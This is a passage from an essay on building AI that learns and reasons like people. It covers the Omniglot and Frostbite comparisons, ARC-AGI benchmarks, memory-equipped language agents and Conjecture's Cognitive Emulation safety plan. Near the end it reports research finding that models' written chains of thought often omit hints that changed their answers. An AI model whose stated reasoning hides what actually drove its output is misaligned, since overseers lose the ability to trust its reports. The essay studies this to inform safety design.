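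The people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so BPL may not really be better than they are. BPL could also draw new examples of a letter after seeing just one. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Neural networks did much better with more training data. One reached an error rate of 1.5% after training on four times as many characters, most of them rotated copies, along with randomly distorted images. This suggests that BPL needed much less data because of its built-in structure, but that the structure didn't give it an ability that networks can't acquire. The structure also has a narrow use, because knowledge of how pens move doesn't help with recognising faces. A designer who wanted similar results with other kinds of images would have to work out how those images are produced too.

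### Two hours of practice or 924

The other test case used by Lake, Ullman and colleagues is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A professional game player practised for about two hours. DeepMind's deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning system, played for 924 hours and still got less than 10% of the professional's score. A later version reached 96% but also needed far more practice than a person. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert on video for two minutes and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of play.

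People can also change goals without retraining. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The network had learned which moves led to points, so it would have needed much more training to do either.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to a new game after years of dealing with objects, goals and other games, while the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They took no position on whether people are born with the ingredients or learn them. This makes their claim easier to defend but less useful to an engineer, who has to decide whether to build in intuitive physics or let a network learn it.

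### Compositionality from practice

Lake himself later produced some of the best evidence that a network can learn one of these ingredients. Philosophers and psychologists had argued since the 1980s that neural networks couldn't combine familiar parts as systematically as people do. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with invented words. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, most people can work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles.

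They trained an ordinary type of network on many thousands of small puzzles like this. The words' meanings changed from one puzzle to the next, so the network couldn't do well by memorising them. It had to learn how to work out meanings from a few examples and combine them. On new puzzles of this kind, 25 people gave the right answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, though partly because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training.

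The network had no built-in mechanism for combining symbols, so the result is evidence against the idea that designers must supply one. But the researchers chose training puzzles that required this skill, which is another way to put human knowledge into a system. The network learned to recombine parts, yet it still failed when the answers had to be longer than any in its training, whereas a person who understands "three times" can usually apply it to longer sequences.

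### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the best-known test of learning from few examples. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough practice or by building the skill in. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. By this standard, the network that nearly matched a professional at Frostbite was far less intelligent than the professional.

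His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles made of grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which red lines act as mirrors and the solver has to draw the reflections of cyan shapes. The rules use only basic ideas about objects, goals, number and geometry, so solving the puzzles doesn't require schooling or a particular language. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, which makes memorising old puzzles much less useful.

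The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of handwritten operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. In 2024, the leading entries trained a neural network further on each puzzle's examples before answering, which brought the best open-source entry to 53.5%. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, then did much better, at about $4,500 per puzzle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% for about $7 per puzzle.

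Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, usually combine several rules and are hard to solve by simple search. Individual people solved about 60% of them on average, though a panel could solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top entry in that year's contest scored 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Many of the stronger systems used a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. This resembles Newell and Simon's heuristic search, except that a trained network proposes the candidates.

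Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system did two to three times worse on the second version of ARC-AGI than on the first. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in how AI systems combine ideas. Results later that year contradicted this conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a system that can run without an internet connection, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

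AlexNot, a recent system with no neural network, shows how far hand-designed principles can go by themselves. Case and Danger built it on the three ideas from cognitive science named in their paper's title, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It tries out short programs, changes the promising ones, and prefers programs that describe the examples most compactly. Handwritten detectors for things like movement and sameness guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. That score is about what the third-placed team got on the hidden puzzles in 2025, but far below 91%.

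The early advantage of built-in knowledge therefore looks much like the pattern Sutton described, but ARC-AGI supports his lesson less clearly than chess does. The 2025 winners trained their systems on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, so the systems had far more practice than a person seeing the format for the first time. Chollet wanted to count such experience against a system, but a percentage of correct answers doesn't account for it.

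### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in full in March 2026, is closer to Frostbite. The player enters a small turn-based game without being told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by trying things. Language models did very badly at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

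In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. This is close to what Lake, Ullman and colleagues thought machines would need. They were right that building a model of a game is a good way to learn it quickly, but Astra did this without anyone having built in a physics engine or a separate theory of goals. The written rules may not show everything that determined its moves, as the example of Claude's arithmetic suggests, but they were good enough to plan with.

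### Giving a language model a memory

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the software around the model. Designers of such software have borrowed ideas from Soar and ACT-R. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes a general design that keeps Soar's kinds of memory and its cycle of proposing, comparing and carrying out actions, but replaces most of the handwritten production rules with a language model.

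In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a well-known example, a simulated town of 25 characters whose behaviour came from a language model. The program stored each character's experiences as sentences. It chose which ones to show the model by adding scores for how recently the character had recalled each memory, how important it was and how relevant it was to the current situation. The recency score fell by 0.5% for every hour in the game, so a memory unused for a week kept about 43% of its recency score. ACT-R uses a different formula for the same purpose. The program also periodically had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and write plans for the day. One character started with the idea of giving a Valentine's Day party. She and others spread the word, and five of the twelve characters she had invited came.

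When planning the trip to the airport, such an agent could retrieve a memory of last March's traffic jam and leave earlier. Soar could do this too, but only if someone had written rules connecting traffic with departure times. A language model has already learned such connections from text. But it has much more trouble remembering what happened to this traveller last March, so it makes sense to add a separate memory.

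In the standard test of ARC-AGI-3, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Results differ greatly under an alternative set-up, the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

| | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
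| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two memory settings switched on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

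*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose memory is easier for people to read. Each agent tries a few actions at a time to test its ideas about a game, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design and training rather than any single component, so the files alone don't explain it.

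These agents are a modest success for the designers of cognitive architectures, because separate memories and a repeated cycle of proposing, testing and acting have proved useful. But an engineer might have thought to give an agent a place to store notes without studying people, and a trained network does nearly all of the agents' thinking.

### Human faculties as a checklist

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide cognition into faculties such as memory and planning, but only to choose tests. A system could pass the memory tests without having a separate memory, and Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that people lack.

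They recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because the parts are getting harder to separate and people will use them together. They admit it is odd that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much this software can matter. The score with the adapter is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what a product can do, while a researcher comparing models would want the same set-up for all of them.

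Burnell and colleagues also say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). ARC-AGI tests some aspects of learning. Its organisers plan a fourth version about inventing new ideas, which is closer to what Deutsch thinks machines can't do.

### Cognitive Emulation

The second reason for copying human thought is safety, which applies whether or not copying makes a machine more capable. In February 2023 the London company Conjecture proposed Cognitive Emulation, a plan for AI systems that reason in human-like steps and stay within roughly human abilities. It wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Deep Blue and AlphaZero both fail that standard, but Botvinnik was trying to build a program that would meet it.

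Conjecture's main worry is what it calls "Magic", computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers of large neural networks usually get new abilities by adding more Magic, and often discover only afterwards what a model can do. Conjecture would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. It doesn't want to copy neurons, since a scanned brain would be as hard to understand as a large neural network. It doesn't mind whether a step runs on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as the step does what it should and nothing unexplained happens in the background.

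Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the design in more detail. Engineers would break a human task into explicit steps and build the most specialised component that could do each one, using language models sparingly. They would collect these components into a library of reliable procedures, and a person would supervise the whole system. For the airport trip, a small language model might read the departure time from an email, an ordinary program might subtract the driving time, and the traveller could see and correct both. Conjecture rules out a single network trained from start to finish to get people to airports, because nobody would know what goals it had acquired.

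The hoped-for benefit is that people already know roughly what humans can do and how they fail. Laws and workplaces rely on this knowledge. Conjecture's test is whether these systems could replace the people in an organisation without greatly changing how it behaves. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected in a comment that people don't know how to build safe organisations out of humans either, giving the example of companies racing to develop AI. Conjecture had partly anticipated this by saying that human thought isn't inherently safe, only more familiar, but the objection still weakens the case for treating human-level ability as a safe limit.

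Critics also asked whether such systems could compete with ordinary AI, or whether the plan would work only if governments stopped everyone else. Conjecture conceded that its approach was slower, and compared it to Deep Blue and the ordinary approach to the far stronger AlphaZero. In an interview that year, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, said he would use the systems to create enormous economic value and offer other people a share if they agreed not to build AGI. This assumes the systems would be valuable enough to trade with before a competitor built something better, which is much of what the critics doubted.

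Leahy also said that someone could make such a system superhuman just by changing some settings, and that it would then stop being safe. Keeping it at human level would therefore depend as much on the people in charge as on the design. Conjecture accepted that a careless or malicious user could still do great harm, and described the plan as trading the danger of AI with unknown goals for the danger of misuse. That could be a good trade, but only if someone can keep such users away from the system.

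Conjecture holds that systems built from such components need to match only the visible logic of human reasoning. This is reasonable for filling in a tax return, where people follow explicit steps, but much harder to accept for chess, where masters rely mostly on recognition. Conjecture counts human intuition as Magic, which its plan is meant to reduce, so a faithful emulation of an expert would contain a good deal of Magic. A fully explicit emulation might play like Pioneer.

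In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software, in which people would write down and test ways of thinking much as programmers do with code. The roadmap alone isn't enough evidence to tell whether that would work on hard problems. The leading AI companies took another route to something that looks similar. Their models write a chain of thought that people can read. But in 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models questions that came with hints, and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Those are old models, but the experiment shows why Conjecture would need the readable steps to be the ones that produce the answer.

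AlexNot meets that condition, because the program it prints is the program that solves the puzzle. Its low score gives a rough idea of how much performance full transparency can sacrifice. Case and Danger suggest ways for language models to turn themselves into hybrids with more readable parts, but they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. Frieder's agents already do some of this on ARC-AGI-2, where they write a program for each puzzle and test it on the examples. A person can then inspect the finished program, though the network that generated it is still as hard to understand.
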